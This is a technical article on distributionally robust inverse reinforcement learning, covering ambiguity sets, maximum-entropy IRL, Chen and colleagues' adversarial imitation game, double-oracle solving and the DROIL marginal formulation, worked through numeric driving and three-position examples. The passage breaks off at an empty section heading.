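# Distributionally Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning: Learning Rewards Against the Worst Plausible Demonstrator

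## What does an ambiguity set add to inverse reinforcement learning?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers what an agent is trying to achieve from a record of what it does. Given a log of the situations a driver faced and the actions they took, an IRL algorithm searches for a reward function, a rule that scores situations, under which the driving makes sense. Engineers use IRL because people can often do a task well without being able to write down a score for it. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gives highway driving as an example. Drivers trade off following distance, distance from the kerb and from pedestrians, speed and lane changes, and Abbeel and Ng, though competent drivers, doubted they could state how much weight they gave each one.

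Distributionally robust IRL keeps the aim of IRL but drops the assumption that the record shows exactly how the demonstrator (the recorded person or agent) behaves. The learner (the algorithm that studies the record) uses a set of distributions of behaviour, called the ambiguity set, instead of the single recorded one. It then picks the reward or policy that does best against the worst distribution in that set.

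### Rewards, policies and features

Researchers usually model the task as a Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution over starting states, and transition probabilities $T(s' \mid s, a)$ that give the chance of landing in state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. It also has a reward and a discount factor $\gamma$, which makes later rewards count for less. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. Running a policy produces a trajectory, a sequence of states and actions $\tau = (s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \dots)$, with probability

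$$p(\tau) = I(s_0)\prod_t T(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)\,\pi(a_t \mid s_t),$$

where $I$ is the starting distribution. Ordinary reinforcement learning takes the reward as given and looks for the policy with the highest expected discounted total. IRL starts from trajectories and looks for the reward.

Most of the theory assumes a linear reward, $R(s) = w \cdot \phi(s)$. Here $\phi(s)$ is a list of features of the state and $w$ a list of weights. The value of a policy then depends on its feature expectations alone, the expected discounted total of each feature along its trajectories:

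$$\mu(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \phi(s_t)\Big], \qquad \text{value of } \pi = w \cdot \mu(\pi).$$

In an example driving task, one feature equals 1 whenever the car has just hit something, and another equals 1 whenever the car is in the middle lane. With weights of −0.9 and 0.1 on these features, a cautious driver with feature expectations (0.01, 6) earns 0.591, and a hurried driver with (0.5, 8) earns 0.35.

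Abbeel and Ng used this to show that if the learner's policy has feature expectations within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the demonstrator's, its value is also within $\varepsilon$ of the demonstrator's, for any true weights whose absolute values sum to at most one. They note that the learner can therefore perform about as well as the demonstrator without recovering the true reward. If the features don't capture all of the true reward, the learner can fall short by an amount proportional to the size of the missing part.

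### Why demonstrations do not settle the reward

Matching the demonstrator's performance is enough while the learner stays in the demonstrator's environment. Learning the reward itself is useful because it should carry over to situations the demonstrator never met, but very different rewards can explain the same behavior. In the driving example, let $c$ be the penalty for a collision and $m$ the reward for a moment in the middle lane. The cautious policy beats the hurried one whenever $0.49c > 2m$, which means $c$ is more than about 4.1 times $m$. Ratios of 5 and 500 therefore explain the cautious driver's choice equally well, but they could lead to very different driving on an icy road.

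In the extreme case, a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* notes, so it fits any record of behaviour. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) called this problem degeneracy and proposed heuristics to remove it, such as preferring the reward that most sharply separates the observed policy from worse ones. More data does not help, because the reward remains unidentifiable even with perfect information about optimal behaviour, as Cao, Cohen and Szpruch state in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*.

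Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, separate reward changes that never alter the optimal policy, such as multiplying every reward by the same positive number, from changes that do alter it, perhaps only in states that no demonstration visited. The second group is dangerous because the learner can't detect these changes from the demonstrations.

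Maximum entropy IRL (MaxEnt IRL), the most popular answer, breaks the tie by a rule. Among all policies whose feature expectations match the recorded ones, it picks the most random. The computation goes round a loop:

1. Start from some weights and compute the policy that maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness. This policy takes each action with probability proportional to the exponential of the action's long-run value.
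2. Compare that policy's feature expectations with the recorded ones.
3. Raise the weight of any feature that the demonstrator collects more of, lower the weight of any feature that the demonstrator collects less of, and repeat until the two agree.

The weights are Lagrange multipliers that penalize failing to match each feature, and they also define the learned reward. When actions have partly random outcomes, the method must count only causal entropy, which is the randomness in the choice of action given what the agent knows at that moment. Gleave and Toyer explain that a learner that also counted the randomness of outcomes would tend to favor risky actions.

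The rule is a sensible convention, and its modern users describe it generously. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026), which applies it to games among very large numbers of players, calls the result "the least biased explanation of the data". "Biased" here means adding assumptions that the features do not support, and does not refer to biases in the demonstrator's choices.

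### The robust problem as a game

An ambiguity set handles uncertainty in the data directly. Write $\theta$ for whatever the learner chooses, reward weights or a policy, and $\ell(\theta, \tau)$ for the loss that this choice incurs on a trajectory. A common choice is an imitation loss, a number that measures how far the learner's behaviour is from the demonstrator's. A learner that trusts the record minimises the average loss over the recorded trajectories. The robust learner solves

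$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{Q \in \mathcal{U}}\ \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim Q}\big[\ell(\theta, \tau)\big],$$

where $\mathcal{U}$ is the ambiguity set. This is a game with two players. The learner commits to $\theta$, and an adversary, knowing $\theta$, replies with the distribution in $\mathcal{U}$ that makes the loss largest. Nobody supposes that the demonstrator is hostile. The adversary is a device for finding the possibility that the learner has prepared for least.

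The result depends on the size of the ambiguity set $\mathcal{U}$. If $\mathcal{U}$ contains only the recorded distribution, the adversary has no choice and the problem reduces to ordinary IRL. If $\mathcal{U}$ contains every distribution, the demonstrations have no effect, since the worst case is the same whatever they show. *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (2021), a review of methods for training robots in simulation, describes the set as a restraint on the adversary that keeps the resulting policies from becoming overly cautious. Conservatism is the performance a learner gives up in ordinary cases to guard against the worst one.

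The general method is called distributionally robust optimisation, and *Distributionally Robust Optimization for Sequential Decision Making* (2018) defines its ambiguity set as a family of distributions that all share the information known in advance. The underlying idea is older. In 1979 the mathematician Flemming Topsøe connected maximum entropy with a game against a worst-case distribution, and Grünwald and Dawid generalised his result in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory* (2004). In their game, a Decision Maker announces a probability for each outcome, and Nature picks the true distribution from a known set. The Decision Maker's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability he gave to the outcome that occurs. If the set is closed and convex, then under very general conditions the announcement with the smallest worst-case expected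 loss is the distribution in the set with the highest entropy.

For example, if we know only that a driver takes the middle lane on 60% of trips, the ambiguity set contains every way of dividing the other 40% between the left and right lanes. The maximum entropy answer is 20% each, and its expected log loss is 0.95 (using natural logarithms) however the driver divides those trips. A guess of 30% left and 10% right has a lower loss, 0.79, if the driver goes left on all of the other 40% of trips, but a higher loss, 1.23, if the driver goes right on all of them.

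So MaxEnt IRL already had an ambiguity set, though few of its users would have described it that way. Gleave and Toyer cite this game as a formal justification for the entropy principle. The robust formulation lets a designer change both the loss and the ambiguity set. Grünwald and Dawid proved their result for general loss functions as well as the logarithmic one, so a designer who cares more about collisions than log-probabilities can put that in the loss. They declined to endorse this approach as a philosophy of inference, and warned that minimax reasoning has problems of its own.

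### What the set can range over

Three things in an IRL problem can be uncertain in this way, and each gives a different adversary.

In one version the adversary chooses the demonstrator's policy, subject to agreement with the recorded features, which turns feature matching itself into a game.

An ambiguity set can also cover the distribution of the recorded data. *Distributionally Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Identifying Multi-Agent Coordinated Sensing* (2024) takes this approach to reconstructing the utility functions of several agents from noisy signals. If the agents are maximising some utilities, their choices should satisfy a system of inequalities. The method looks for the utilities that come closest to satisfying that system on average, under the worst distribution of datasets near the noisy one observed.

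The third adversary controls the transition dynamics, while the demonstrator's policy stays fixed. For example, someone might record a robot arm on one table and deploy the learner on a more slippery one. In *When Dynamics Shift, Robust Task Inference Wins* (2026), the adversary may change the transition probabilities after each state and action, as long as no event's probability moves by more than a fixed amount. It picks the change that makes the imitation loss largest, and the learner picks a policy from a family to keep that loss small. The learner has only trajectories from the original dynamics.

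An ambiguity set over demonstrators accounts for doubt about the demonstrations themselves, whereas a worst case over rewards accounts only for doubt about which reward explains them. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020) observe in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* that infinitely many rewards usually fit a set of demonstrations, and that many IRL methods therefore prepare for the worst of them. They argue that this leads to overly cautious behavior, such as a robot refusing to cross a new patch of red flooring because it might be lava. Their own method balances the average reward function against the worst few per cent, but it still takes the demonstrations at face value.

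### Three shapes of set

A moment set contains every demonstrator policy whose average features match the recorded ones, exactly or within a tolerance. The other two common sets are balls, which contain every distribution within a chosen radius of a nominal one, usually the distribution of the recorded demonstrations.

The radius of a Wasserstein set is a Wasserstein distance, the least effort needed to turn one distribution into another by moving probability mass. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues, 2026) compares this to reshaping one pile of sand into another, where the effort depends on how much sand moves and how far. The designer has to choose the ground metric, which defines the distance between single outcomes.

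The radius of a KL set is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities two distributions give each outcome and ignores how similar the outcomes are. It is infinite if the first distribution gives positive probability to an outcome that has zero probability under the second. Suppose a driver keeps a gap of exactly 2.0 seconds to the car in front on every recorded trip. A driver who always keeps 2.1 seconds is infinitely far away by KL divergence, but 0.1 away by Wasserstein distance if the ground metric is the difference in seconds.

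### Two methods with misleading names

*Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Zhao and Wu, 2026) learns the whole distribution of the reward for each state and action, which is different from distributionally robust IRL. One motivation is that dopamine signals, which seem to act as a reward for animals, vary from trial to trial. The method compares the demonstrator's and learner's full distributions of returns, whereas ordinary IRL compares their averages. It can also train a cautious policy that concentrates on the worst 5% of returns.

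The Wasserstein distance can also cause confusion because it has several uses in this field. Zhu and colleagues list the ambiguity set as one use, alongside others such as reward signal and regulariser. In *Wasserstein Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Xiao, Herman and colleagues (2019) use it as a training loss. They train the policy to reduce the distance between the learner's occupancy measure (how often, in expectation, a policy visits each state-action pair) and the demonstrator's. In their robotics experiments, a single demonstration was enough.

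Both methods keep the demonstrator's distribution fixed at the one estimated from the data, and neither takes a worst case over a set of possible demonstrators. The word "adversarial" in one of the titles refers to the contest between a policy and a reward function, which both methods contain.

### Actual and intended behaviour

A distribution near the recorded one might be the true one for two reasons. The first is sampling error. The record holds finitely many trips, so its averages differ by chance from those of the demonstrator's actual behaviour, the distribution of what they really do. The second is systematic bias. The demonstrator may regularly fall short of their own aims, which creates a gap between their actual behaviour and their intended behaviour, meaning what they would do if they pursued their reward without bias.

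Abbeel and Ng already left room for the second gap when they assumed a demonstrator who tries to maximise a reward "without necessarily succeeding". Their guarantee, however, concerns the first. With $k$ features, they showed that

$$m \ \ge\ \frac{2k}{(\varepsilon(1-\gamma))^2}\,\log\frac{2k}{\delta}$$

recorded trajectories are enough for the learner to come within $\varepsilon$ of the demonstrator's performance with probability at least $1-\delta$. Halving $\varepsilon$ takes four times as many trajectories, and with enough of them the sampling error becomes as small as one likes. The yardstick throughout is how well the demonstrator actually did.

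MaxEnt IRL allows for only a particular kind of imperfect demonstrator. Gleave and Toyer describe its randomness bonus as a way to treat suboptimal actions as random mistakes, which become rarer as they become worse. A driver who means to stay two seconds behind the car in front, but always misjudges the distance and stays 1.2 seconds behind, is making a systematic mistake. Data from another ten thousand trips would give a very precise estimate of the 1.2-second gap, but wouldn't reveal that he means to leave two.

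## How does learning against the worst demonstrator consistent with the data work?

MaxEnt IRL pairs a moment set with the logarithmic loss. In *Adversarial Inverse Optimal Control for General Imitation Learning Losses and Embodiment Transfer* (2016), Chen, Monfort and colleagues kept the moment set but let the designer choose the loss. Inverse optimal control is control engineering's name for much the same problem as IRL. The learner chooses a policy, and an adversary then chooses the demonstrator behaviour that the learner imitates worst. The adversary may choose any behaviour whose feature expectations equal the recorded ones.

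### The game

Both players choose policies that run for a fixed number of steps. Write $\hat\pi$ for the learner's policy, $\check\pi$ for the adversary's, $\hat s_t$ and $\check s_t$ for the states they reach at step $t$, and $\tilde\mu$ for the recorded feature expectations. The game is

$$\min_{\hat\pi}\ \max_{\check\pi\,:\,\mu(\check\pi)=\tilde\mu}\ L(\hat\pi,\check\pi),\qquad L(\hat\pi,\check\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \ell(\hat s_t,\check s_t)\Big].$$

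The function $\ell$ is the imitation loss at a single step. For a car, it could be the distance in metres between the learner's position and the demonstrator's, or it could be 1 when the two are in different lanes and 0 otherwise. The two policies run independently, so neither player's actions affect the other's state.

The game uses the recorded features only to restrict the adversary and the loss only to score the learner. Chen and colleagues call these jobs rationalising the demonstrations and imitating them, and earlier methods did both with one formula. Maximum margin planning, for instance, searches for a reward under which the demonstrated trajectories score higher than every alternative by a margin that grows with how different the alternative is. This amounts to minimising a hinge loss, just as MaxEnt IRL amounts to minimising a logarithmic loss. An engineer who trains a car with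 MaxEnt IRL but cares about its distance in metres from the human driver's line can measure that distance only after training. In the adversarial game, she can write it into $\ell$ and still use speed, following distance and lane as the features.

The designer has a lot of freedom in choosing $\ell$, which doesn't have to be smooth or convex because the game uses it only as a table of numbers. The loss must add up over the steps, so that the expected loss is a weighted average over pairs of policies, which is linear in the learner's probabilities and in the adversary's. This makes the game bilinear, so von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that it has a solution. A loss on actions also works if the designer redefines the state to include the last action.

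The logarithmic loss is not bilinear, so it needs a separate argument. Bashiri, Ziebart and Zhang gave one in *Distributionally Robust Imitation Learning* (2021). They let each player choose a probability distribution over whole trajectories and showed that the solution under this loss is the MaxEnt IRL distribution.

The same approach had already worked for classification. Finding the classifier that makes the fewest mistakes on the training data is generally NP-hard, so the usual method treats the data as exact and replaces the count of mistakes with a convex surrogate. Asif, Xing and colleagues (2015), in *Adversarial Cost-Sensitive Classification*, instead kept the exact loss and treated properties of the training data as uncertain. Chen and colleagues build on their work.

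The choice of loss affects how accurately the learned policy predicts actions. Bashiri and colleagues trained policies on a grid with four losses: a flat penalty for any mismatch, a penalty for mismatched actions only, random numbers, and the straight-line distance between the learner's and demonstrator's positions. The distance loss led to the fewest mispredicted actions. This result comes from one grid, where distance is a natural measure of error, so designers of other tasks will have to find a loss that suits them.

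*Of Moments and Matching* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) presents moment-matching games in which the adversary chooses how to measure the difference between the learner and the expert, whereas in Chen and colleagues' game the designer fixes that measure and the adversary chooses the expert.

### A three-position example

Suppose a demonstrator picks position 0, 1 or 2 on each trip. The recorded mean position is 1, and the loss is the distance between the learner's position and the demonstrator's.

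Any demonstrator with a mean of 1 must visit the two ends equally often. So the adversary chooses only the probability $p$ of position 0, which is also the probability of position 2. On average, a learner at position 1 loses $2p$, while a learner at either end loses 1 whatever $p$ is. The table shows the learner's expected loss against three possible demonstrators.

| Learner's position | Half the trips to each end | A quarter to each end, half to the middle | Always the middle |
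|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The adversary sends half the trips to each end, the learner loses 1 wherever it goes, and the value of the game is 1. All three positions have the same worst case, so the learner has no reason within the game to prefer the middle, even though the middle is never worse than the ends and is often better. A designer would want a rule for breaking such ties.

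Now suppose the learner also has to match the recorded mean of the squared position, 1.5. The mean square of a demonstrator in the set is $(1-2p)+4p=1+2p$, so $p$ must be 0.25, which leaves only the demonstrator in the table's third column. The learner's only best choice is position 1, and the value falls to 0.5.

Given only the mean, MaxEnt IRL would assume that the demonstrator visits each position on a third of trips, whereas the adversary in the distance game never visits the middle. Bashiri and colleagues explain the difference with a generalised entropy, the lowest expected loss that anyone could achieve against a given distribution. This entropy is highest for the uniform distribution when the loss is logarithmic, and for the distribution with half its mass at each end when the loss is distance.

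When the recorded mean is off-center, the robust learner may go to an end even if the middle would have been better. If the mean is 1.2, a learner at position 2 always loses 0.8, while a learner at position 1 could lose as much as 1 if the demonstrator split their trips 40–60 between the two ends. The robust learner therefore goes to position 2. If the demonstrator actually went to position 1 on 80% of trips and position 2 on the rest, the learner would have lost only 0.2 at position 1.

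### How the constraints become reward weights

The matching condition applies to the average over everything the adversary does, which makes the game awkward to solve directly. Chen and colleagues remove it with Lagrange multipliers, one per feature, collected in a vector $w$. The adversary may now choose any policy, but a third term penalises mismatches:

$$\min_{\hat\pi}\ \max_{\check\pi}\ \min_{w}\ L(\hat\pi,\check\pi)+w\cdot\big(\mu(\check\pi)-\tilde\mu\big).$$

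If the adversary collects too much or too little of some feature, a large enough weight of the right sign drives its payoff as low as one likes. It therefore matches the record of its own accord. The expression is linear in each player's probabilities and in $w$, so the order of the minimum and maximum operations can change without changing the value:

$$\min_{w}\ \Big\{\min_{\hat\pi}\ \max_{\check\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \ell(\hat s_t,\check s_t)+w\cdot\phi(\check s_t)\Big]-w\cdot\tilde\mu\Big\}.$$

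For a fixed $w$ and a fixed learner, the adversary solves an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. In each state, it receives the learner's expected loss when the demonstrator is there, plus $w\cdot\phi(s)$. This second term has the same form as the linear reward in IRL, so the multipliers act as reward weights. The adversary's demonstrators are optimal for the sum of reward and loss, but may not be optimal for the reward alone.

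Training finds the weights $w$ with the same loop as MaxEnt IRL, except that each round solves this game and compares the adversary's feature expectations with the recorded ones. The objective is convex in $w$, so the loop can't get stuck in a poor local solution.

In the three-position example with both averages matched, the solution puts a weight of 2 on the position and −1 on its square, so the rewards for positions 0, 1 and 2 are 0, 1 and 0. Against a learner at position 1, the adversary gets a loss of 1 and no reward at either end, and a reward of 1 and no loss in the middle. The total is 1 at all three positions, so the adversary does equally well by visiting them in the recorded proportions. The reward is a sensible explanation of the trips, because this demonstrator seems to prefer the middle.

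With the mean alone, every weight between −1 and 1 solves the game. The record leaves open whether the demonstrator prefers left or right.

The inferred reward also depends on the imitation loss $\ell$. Doubling $\ell$ doubles the weights but never changes which policy is optimal. Replacing distance with squared distance, or with a count of mismatches, can change the weights in ways that alter the optimal policy. This dependence matters to a designer who wants to use the reward elsewhere.

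### Solving the game with double oracle

Any random policy is a mixture of deterministic ones, which always take the same action in the same situation. The game for a fixed $w$ is therefore a table with a row for each of the learner's deterministic policies and a column for each of the adversary's. Each cell holds the expected loss for that pair plus the adversary's reward. This table is too large to write out for a realistic task. Even a 9×9 grid with four possible moves has more than $10^{40}$ deterministic rules for a single time step.

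Chen and colleagues use the double oracle algorithm, which McMahan, Gordon and Blum introduced in *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary* (2003) for a robot that had to cross a building past sensors it could not detect. The algorithm works on a small part of the table and adds to it only when a player has something better to do:

1. Give each player one policy, or a handful.
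2. Solve the small game, which is a linear program. The result is a mixture of policies for each player and a value.
3. Hold the learner's mixture fixed and find the adversary's best reply among all possible policies. This is a planning problem with known rewards, and standard dynamic programming solves it quickly. If the reply beats the current value, add it as a column.
4. Solve the enlarged game, hold the adversary's mixture fixed and find the learner's best reply in the same way. If it lowers the loss, add it as a row.
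5. Go back to step 2, and stop when neither player can improve.

In the three-position example with a weight of zero, both players start at position 0, for a value of 0. The adversary's best reply is position 2, which raises the learner's loss to 2, and the learner's best reply to that is also position 2. Each player can now choose position 0 or 2, and the solution of this small game is for each to choose between them with a coin toss, for a value of 1. No position does better for either player, so the algorithm stops. The adversary's mean position is 1, which matches the record, so the weight needs no adjustment. The algorithm never added position 1 to the table, and the learner ends up with a coin toss between 0 and 2, although always choosing position 1 has the same worst case and would often do better.

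McMahan and colleagues point out that the best replies also give bounds on the value of the full game. The value is at least the learner's loss from its best reply to the adversary's current mixture, and at most the adversary's gain from its best reply to the learner's current mixture. In the example, the bounds start at 0 and 2 and meet at 1. A user can stop early and know the largest possible error.

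The algorithm always finishes, because there are finitely many deterministic policies and every round before the last adds at least one new policy. In the worst case it adds them all and takes longer than solving the whole table. In practice it usually stops early. On a 135×113 map with 92 possible sensor placements, McMahan and colleagues needed 30 rounds and 18 seconds, against 8,713 seconds for a general linear programming solver. The solver ran short of memory on that problem, which exaggerates the gap.

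Double oracle has been observed to converge quickly, but this isn't guaranteed. In *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games*, Zhang and Sandholm (2024) constructed games on which it is very slow. In one of them, each player writes a number with $k$ binary digits, and the larger number wins one point, or two if it is larger by exactly one. The best reply is never more than one above the largest number already in play, so from a random start the algorithm moves up one number at a time and needs on the order of $2^k$ rounds. These games are not imitation problems, but Bashiri and colleagues raise the same concern about imitation, where a few policies are not guaranteed to be enough. They replace the table with a problem of polynomial size. Training also multiplies the computation, because each change to $w$ requires solving another game.

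### Fisher consistency

A training method is Fisher consistent if, given unlimited data and rich enough features, it would find the policy that minimises the loss the designer cares about. Chen and colleagues prove that their method has this property for every loss that adds up over states. They take "rich enough" to mean that the moment set contains only the demonstrator's true policy. The adversary must then choose that policy, so the game reduces to minimising the loss against the true demonstrator.

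The property follows almost entirely from the assumption, but it is still worth having because maximum margin planning lacks it. *Consistent Robust Adversarial Prediction for General Multiclass Classification* (Fathony, Asif and colleagues, 2018) discusses the hinge loss behind that method in the single-decision case. For each recorded choice, the penalty is 1 plus the highest score among the other options, minus the score of the chosen option, or zero if that is negative. Suppose a driver takes the left lane on 40% of trips and the middle and right lanes on 30% each. If all lanes have the same score, the average penalty is 1. Giving the left lane a small lead $\delta$ raises the average penalty to $0.4(1-\delta)+0.6(1+\delta)=1+0.2\delta$. Training therefore leaves the lanes tied, even with unlimited data, and the learned scores don't identify the left lane as the best guess.

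When the loss adds up over states, the features are rich enough if they fix the probability of each state at each step, which one yes-or-no feature per state and step would do. Chen and colleagues' largest practical task has 305 states and sequences of about 376 steps, so it would need roughly 115,000 such features, but they used 33. Real applications are therefore far from meeting the theorem's condition, and the adversary can choose among many demonstrators consistent with the data.

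The theorem is also about the demonstrator's actual policy, so a Fisher consistent learner would copy the driver's 1.2-second gap even though the driver means to leave two seconds.

### The generalisation bound

A second theorem covers the case where the features don't fully constrain the adversary. If the moment set contains the demonstrator's actual policy with probability at least $1-\alpha$, then the learner's loss against the actual demonstrator exceeds the value of the game with probability at most $\alpha$. This is because the adversary picks the worst policy in the set, so the learner's loss against any policy in the set, including the actual one, is no greater.

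The bound depends on coverage, and exact matching has poor coverage. Suppose the demonstrator in the three-position example goes to each end on a quarter of trips and to the middle on half, and the record holds 100 trips. The recorded mean equals 1 exactly in only about 5.6% of such records, and the mean and the mean square are both exactly right in about 0.9%. When the recorded values don't match exactly, the actual policy lies outside the set and the theorem doesn't apply.

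Adding the mean square lowered the value of the game from 1 to 0.5 and cut the coverage by a factor of six. The conditions of the two theorems are hard to satisfy together, because Fisher consistency needs a set with a single policy and the bound needs a set that is likely to contain the actual policy. The theorem holds for any convex set, so a designer can accept feature averages within some tolerance of the recorded ones, but this raises the value of the game.

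Missing the set by a little does only a little damage. Let $V$ be the value of the game and $\pi$ any demonstrator policy at all, inside the set or outside it. The Lagrangian form implies that

$$L(\hat\pi,\pi)\ \le\ V+w\cdot\big(\tilde\mu-\mu(\pi)\big),$$

because at the solution no policy gives the adversary more than $V$ once the reward terms are included. Suppose the 100 trips happen to split 20, 60 and 20. The mean is still 1, but the mean square is 1.4, and the value of the game is 0.4. The learner goes to position 1 and loses 0.5 against the actual demonstrator. The excess of 0.1 is the error in the mean square times its weight. Large weights are therefore a warning, because they magnify small errors in the recorded averages.

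The inequality also holds for the demonstrator's intended policy, but the last term then includes the gap between the average features of actual and intended behaviour.

### A learner with a different body

The demonstrator and the learner can move differently. Chen and colleagues give the example of a robot that learns from a slower one that can walk over barriers. If the learner copied the demonstrator's actions, it would walk into the first barrier. In the game, the adversary's policy runs under the demonstrator's transition probabilities and the learner's policy under its own. The recorded features constrain the adversary's policy, and the loss compares the states that the two players reach. The double oracle algorithm finds each player's best reply by planning with that player's transition probabilities.

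In the three-position example, a barrier that kept the learner out of position 1 would delete a row of the table. With both averages matched, the value would rise from 0.5 to 1, because the learner could no longer stand where the demonstrator usually stands and would have to do the best it could with the remaining positions.

This requires accurate models of both environments. MaxEnt IRL can perform poorly when the two differ, and Viano, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, bound the loss in performance by the distance between the two sets of transition probabilities. Learning with unknown dynamics requires an adversary that controls the transitions. Zakka, Zeng and colleagues (2021), in *XIRL*, instead learned visual reward functions from videos of demonstrators with very different bodies.

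### Irrelevant loops

Chen and colleagues also criticise MaxEnt IRL for being sensitive to parts of the environment that no demonstrator visits. In a deterministic world, MaxEnt IRL gives each path a probability proportional to $e^{-\text{cost}}$, so the sum of $e^{-\text{cost}}$ over all possible paths must be finite.

Suppose a road runs through a junction to a destination, and two side streets with identical features each loop back to the junction at cost $C$. There are $2^i$ paths that make $i$ loops, and they contribute a term proportional to $2^i e^{-iC}$. The sum over all $i$ is finite only if $C$ is greater than $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. With a single side street, any positive $C$ would be enough. Adding the second street therefore rules out every loop cost between 0 and 0.69, even if nobody drives down it, and the estimated reward may have to change as a result.

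A time limit keeps the sum finite but doesn't remove the distortion. If $C$ is 0.5, each additional loop multiplies the total probability by about 0.61 when there is one side street and by about 1.21 when there are two. With two side streets, MaxEnt IRL therefore predicts that drivers will mostly keep looping.

The adversarial game has no sum over paths. A policy that drives in circles enters the table only if it is one player's best reply, and duplicating a street doesn't make that policy a better reply. Abbeel and Ng's feature-matching algorithm also avoids the sum, but it accepts any mixture of policies whose feature averages match the demonstrations, and Chen and colleagues note that switching between extreme policies often imitates badly. In their game, the weights and the loss determine which policies are competitive enough to join the mixture. Extreme policies can still join when the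 features are poor, as the coin toss between positions 0 and 2 showed.

### What the 2016 experiments found

Chen and colleagues tested the method on simulated grids and on recordings of a human camera operator. In the standard grid task, a robot crosses a 9×9 grid to a target, and each move goes as intended with probability 0.7. They simulated 200 trajectories and used half for training and half for testing. The loss was the straight-line distance between the learner and the demonstrator at each step. They compared the adversarial learner with maximum margin planning, which used the same loss to set its margin.

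The adversarial learner had the lower average loss in every setting Chen and colleagues tried, including larger and smaller grids, noisier costs and less reliable movement. Both methods got worse as the task got harder. The number of training trajectories made little difference, which they attribute to the efficiency of methods that estimate the demonstrator's costs. The adversarial learner also did better when it could not move as the demonstrator did. In one test, the demonstrator moved without error, while the learner's moves went as intended only 50% to 90% of the time. In another, between 20 and 60 obstacles blocked the learner but not the demonstrator.

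Maximum margin planning was the only competitor on the grids, so those results include no direct comparison with MaxEnt IRL. Maximum margin planning isn't Fisher consistent, so there was already a theoretical reason to expect it to struggle with imperfect demonstrations.

The imperfections in the demonstrations were also mild. The cost of each grid cell was a weighted sum of seven features plus a random amount drawn separately for each cell, and the demonstrator followed the best policy for those costs. The features could not fully explain the behaviour, but the demonstrator had no consistent bias like that of the driver who always misjudges distance. The experiment could not have penalised a learner for copying such a bias, because the loss compared the learner's behaviour with the demonstrator's.

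The camera task used demonstrations from a human expert who filmed high school basketball games. The data consisted of 46 sequences at 60 frames per second, averaging 376 frames, or about six seconds. Chen and colleagues divided the camera's horizontal angle into 61 levels and its turning speed into five, giving 305 states. They trained on 23 sequences and tested on the other 23, with the squared difference in angle as the main measure.

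They compared the adversarial learner with three forms of linear regression and with maximum margin planning. Two of the regressions produced jerky camera movement because the predicted angle jumped whenever the players moved. The third, which also used the camera's previous position, followed the operator's path at first but then drifted away from it. Maximum margin planning did so badly that they left its results out of the charts. The adversarial learner moved more smoothly than the regressions, and its squared and absolute errors were significantly lower.

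The test used 23 short sequences from one kind of event, so it is modest evidence that the method can imitate a person. A skilled operator may also have consistent habits, such as turning a fraction of a second late when play changes direction. The test scored each method by how close its angles were to the operator's, so a learner that reproduced this delay would have scored better than one that removed it.

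## Can the game be solved without enumerating every policy?

The game can be solved without enumerating every policy for any loss that adds up over the steps of a task. With $|S|$ states, $|A|$ actions and $N$ steps, the full double oracle table has $|A|^{|S|N}$ rows, because each deterministic policy fixes an action for every state at every step. For a 20-step task on a 9×9 grid with four moves, that is about $10^{975}$ rows. Bashiri and colleagues, who named the game distributionally robust imitation learning (DROIL), found a way to describe each player on that task with 6,480 numbers.

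### Counting visits instead of policies

Because the imitation loss and the features both add up over steps, the game depends on a policy only through its state-action marginals, which are the probabilities that the player is in a given state and takes a given action at each step. These are $p_t(s,a)$ for the learner and $q_t(s,a)$ for the adversary. For example, a driver who tosses a coin at home to choose between two routes has the same marginals as one who tosses it where the routes part, so the two policies are equivalent in the game.

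Marginals must be non-negative, agree with the starting distribution at the first step, and satisfy a flow constraint at every later one:

$$\sum_a p_{t+1}(s',a)=\sum_{s,a}p_t(s,a)\,T(s'\mid s,a).$$

The right side is the probability of arriving in state $s'$, and the left side is the probability of taking an action there. These constraints are linear, and any numbers that satisfy them are the marginals of a real policy, which takes action $a$ in state $s$ at step $t$ with probability $p_t(s,a)/\sum_{a'}p_t(s,a')$. Searching over marginals therefore does not exclude any policy.

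Let $L$ be the table of losses for every pairing of a learner's state and action with a demonstrator's, and $\Phi$ the table of features. The game becomes

$$\min_w\ \max_q\ \min_p\ \sum_t p_t^\top L\,q_t + w\cdot\Big(\Phi\sum_t q_t-\tilde\mu\Big).$$

Each player has $|S||A|N$ variables, so their number grows linearly with the length of the task instead of exponentially. If the learner's body differs from the demonstrator's, its flow constraints only need to use its own transition probabilities.

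Bashiri and colleagues also treat stationary policies, which follow the same rule at every step. Here the variables are occupancy measures, with one number per state-action pair, and the factor $N$ disappears. Each valid occupancy measure corresponds to exactly one stationary policy.

This version multiplies the two players' total visits without accounting for when they happened. Suppose a demonstrator cycles through positions 0, 1 and 2, spending a third of the time at each, and the loss is the distance between the learner and the demonstrator. A learner that copies the cycle exactly has zero loss at every step. But the stationary formula compares every learner visit with every demonstrator visit, so it gives this learner an average loss of 0.89. A learner that stays at position 1 gets 0.67, so the formula ranks it above a perfect imitator. This is a reason to be careful about using the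 learner's stationary policy directly.

### A penalty in place of exact matching

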